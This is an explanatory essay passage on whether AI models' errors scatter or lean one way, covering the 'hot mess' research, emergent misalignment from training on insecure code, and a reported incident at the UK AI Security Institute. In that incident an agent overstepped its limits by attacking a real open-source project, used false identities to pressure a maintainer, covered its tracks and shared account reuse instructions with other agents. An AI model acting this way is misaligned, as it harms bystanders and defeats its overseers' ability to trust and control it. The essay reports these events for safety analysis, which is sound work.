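Planting errors can make a model repeat a mistake, but it doesn't show which way the model's own mistakes tend to lean. If those mistakes are random, most of them cancel out, but if they lean one way, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. The most direct attempt to measure the difference is a 2026 paper that grew out of an essay by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein.

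### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that many fears about highly intelligent AI assume it would pursue one goal consistently. He proposed instead that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. An incoherent AI could still cause harm, but he expected the harm to resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover.

He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entries ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence.

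This is weak evidence. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He noted that a clever animal's behaviour may look incoherent only because people can't follow its plans, and that an agent could become less coherent and still get better at achieving its aims.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

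error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

Suppose two imitators have to file an invoice for mending a printer under one of four headings, and "repairs" is correct. Both get it wrong in 60 runs out of 100. The first picks the same wrong heading every time it errs, while the second spreads its errors evenly across the three wrong headings.

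| | First imitator | Second imitator |
|---|---|---|
| "Repairs" (correct) | 40 runs | 40 runs |
| "Equipment" | 60 runs | 20 runs |
| "Stationery" | 0 runs | 20 runs |
| "Postage" | 0 runs | 20 runs |
| Bias² | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Variance | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Error-incoherence | 40% | 60% |

These figures come from writing each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen heading and a 0 for each of the others. A wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so both imitators have an average error of 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The first imitator's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). Its squared distance from (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.36 + 0.36, or 0.72, and the remaining 0.48 is variance. For the second imitator, the squared distance is 0.48 and the variance is 0.72.

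For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on KL divergence:

average log loss = KL(right answer ‖ average prediction) + average KL(average prediction ‖ single prediction).

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The "average prediction" comes from averaging the logarithms of the model's probabilities. Squared distance gave similar results.

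### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested several models that were then current, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks were graduate-level science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

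The clearest result is that, in every setting, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that longer reasoning makes errors more incoherent. On some questions, a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

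Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as model size increased. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose slightly, but the trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

All of these models have had reinforcement learning as well as imitation training. In one experiment, however, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes by imitation alone. They recorded many runs of an optimiser, a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface, and trained the networks to predict its next step, written out as digits. Each network then started from new points and continued from its own steps, as an imitator does once it works alone.

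Larger networks got closer to the function's minimum. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was random. They learned where the optimiser was heading sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This supports the view that a good imitator's errors scatter, and it is the only experiment in the paper that tests imitation alone. But the optimiser always takes the same step from the same point and has one simple objective. Human demonstrators are less predictable, and a network that copies them could pick up systematic errors that this experiment could not have produced.

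### Criticism and replies

Soon after the paper appeared, a critic posting as RobertM published *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He accepted that the experiments could support a claim about task length, but not the claims about larger models. In his reading, errors mostly stayed as coherent or became more coherent as models grew. He also objected that "incoherent" normally describes a confused agent, whereas the paper uses it for the share of error that comes from variance. By that measure, a model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, and he saw no reason to find that reassuring.

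Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper and called parts of the post sloppy, but he defended the paper. He pointed out that greater intelligence went with greater error-incoherence in two of the paper's three main comparisons. However, only one of those two, the optimiser experiment, measured AI systems; the other was his 2023 survey. The blog post by Hägele and colleagues now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better than the hot mess theory does.

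They also disagreed about deceptive models. RobertM thought the paper excluded them by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would appear as bias. But RobertM, replying to another commenter, had written that deceptive models look friendly while someone is measuring them. He is right about timed deviations. If an imitator deviates only on the largest payment of the year, thirty runs of a filing question will not detect that deviation as either bias or variance.

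A high share of variance can also hide a lean that matters. Suppose an imitator makes a series of decisions, with the same lean each time and independent random errors. Its accumulated lean equals the typical net random error after I/(1 − I) steps, where I is its error-incoherence. That takes nine steps at an error-incoherence of 90%, 99 steps at 99%, and about 10,000 steps at 99.99%. The ledger with a lean of one cent per entry is an example of the last case, since nearly all of its error on any single entry is random.

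Hägele and colleagues measure bias separately for each question, so a model can be biased in their sense without its errors leaning one way across questions. An imitator that always misfiles printer repairs under "equipment" and courier fees under "travel" has a large bias on both, but the two mistakes need not favour the same supplier or contribute to the same fraud.

### Direction within a single run

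The five-step fraud depends on whether the errors within one run fit together, but the paper compares the results of separate runs. A co-author acknowledged in a reply to RobertM's post that they had studied "cross-sample error-consistency" and not whether the errors in a single transcript are correlated.

Errors can look random across many runs and still lean one way within each run. Suppose the bookkeeper's imitator picks one of a thousand suppliers at random each day and rounds every unclear invoice in that supplier's favour. Over many days no supplier would stand out, so almost all of the error would count as variance, even though every error on a given day would benefit the same company. Nam and colleagues saw something similar in their planted-error experiments, where the models tended to repeat whichever wrong answer was already in the conversation.

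The way the paper scores software repairs shows the same limitation. Each repair either passes or fails a set of tests. If a model fails a certain test in a share p of its runs, then

bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p), and error-incoherence = 1 − p.

Error-incoherence here depends only on how often the model fails the test. It is zero if the model fails every time, even with a different bug each time. Rare failures always look random by this measure. A model that fails in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, even if it inserts the same deliberate flaw each time.

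Variance between runs is more informative about what happens when someone combines many copies. Sohl-Dickstein argued that a model with high variance and little bias would be safer because its unwanted goals would differ between copies and change over time. The claim about differences between copies follows from the measurements if they cover the situations in which the unwanted goals would show. The claim about change over time doesn't follow, because each run can keep to one direction from beginning to end even if other runs take different directions.

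### A lean learned from narrow examples

Imitation can also spread a lean from one subject to others, as Betley, Tan and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with code that contains security flaws, without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for.

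On eight questions that the researchers chose, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the trained model's answers said that AIs should enslave people. Because the questions were selected, the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would give such answers in ordinary conversation.

A comparison by Betley and colleagues suggests why this happened. They trained another copy on the same flawed code, but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, and that copy did not become hostile. The code was identical, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably malicious, unlike someone who provides it for a class. Predicting what the careless bookkeeper will do next involves the same inference, but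 in the first copy the conclusion carried over to unrelated subjects.

The researchers' follow-up in *Nature*, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. It also reports the effect in a base model, for questions placed inside a code template. This matters because GPT-4o, unlike a base model, had already been through reinforcement learning. The additional training was imitation in both cases, since it rewarded the models only for reproducing the examples.

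All 6,000 examples contained the same kind of fault, so the lean did not come from scattered copying errors. The experiment therefore shows that a consistent fault in a small part of the records can affect behaviour far outside that part, not that an imitator of honest people would turn hostile. If a company trained its imitator further on the files of a branch that secretly padded its expense claims, the imitator might also behave badly in work unrelated to expenses.

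The hostile answers would also look mostly random by the measure for pass-or-fail outcomes. If a model answers a question with hostility in 20% of runs, its error-incoherence on that question is 80%. Yet training gave those answers a recognisable direction.

### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, a model persisted in a harmful course of action over many steps during tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

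According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

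These steps were sustained and directed. A false identity does not help the attack unless the agent then uses it to press for approval, and each later step depended on what the agent had already done. The five-step fraud has the same structure, which independent slips would almost never produce.

The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

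| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports nine runs out of 43. If we treat each run as a pass or a fail, Mythos 5's error-incoherence is 79%. By that measure its misbehaviour was mostly random, though the worst of it was a long, organised attempt at deception.

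The nine runs were not independent, so the 21% estimate is uncertain. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though other agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

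The institute later reran the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 again attacked "frequently". The behaviour was therefore not an accident of one run. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

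Mythos 5's developer trained it by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and according to the institute, the agent did all this to complete its assigned task. Rewards for completing difficult tasks encourage that kind of persistence. An imitator of human security testers would have much less reason to attack a bystander's project, because testers who do so risk their jobs and a criminal charge. The incident shows that present AI agents can deviate in a sustained and directed way, but it is weak evidence about whether imitation alone would make them do it.

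### Why more copies do not remove a shared lean

Individual copies of the two printer-invoice imitators are equally accurate. But suppose the owner of the company runs 101 copies of each and files the invoice under the heading that gets the most votes. With the second imitator, whose errors scatter, the invoice is filed under "repairs" about 99% of the time. With the first, this happens about 2% of the time, because most of the copies vote for "equipment".

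When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change. They note that an agent acting in the world can rarely average its attempts this way, because it can't go back and try an action again.

Copies can also share errors that change from one occasion to the next, for example when a badly designed form misleads all of them on the same day. If every pair of N copies has errors with correlation c, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as this number of independent copies would:

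N / (1 + (N − 1)c).

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than ten.

Training a new network from scratch may not help much either. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger thought that separately trained networks behave alike, based on findings that large networks vary little from one training run to another. He expected them to vary even less as they grew. The hot mess results are compatible with this, because two networks could each give scattered answers and still lean the same way. Hägele and colleagues kept one trained model and varied the random choices it made while answering, whereas Hubinger was comparing separately trained models.

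Another participant in the 2021 debate worried that networks trained together as a safeguard might all share the same odd errors. Cohen agreed that they might, and said he claimed a solution only for an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. Hägele and colleagues cite research suggesting that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in Mythos 5 and in models from other developers, although Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports a September 2026 finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

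Shared errors weaken Christiano's proposal to have three copies vote on each action. If the copies failed independently, voting would cut a failure rate of 1% to about 0.03%. But if half of each copy's failures come from a weakness that makes all the copies fail at once, the vote fails at least 0.5% of the time, no matter how many copies vote.
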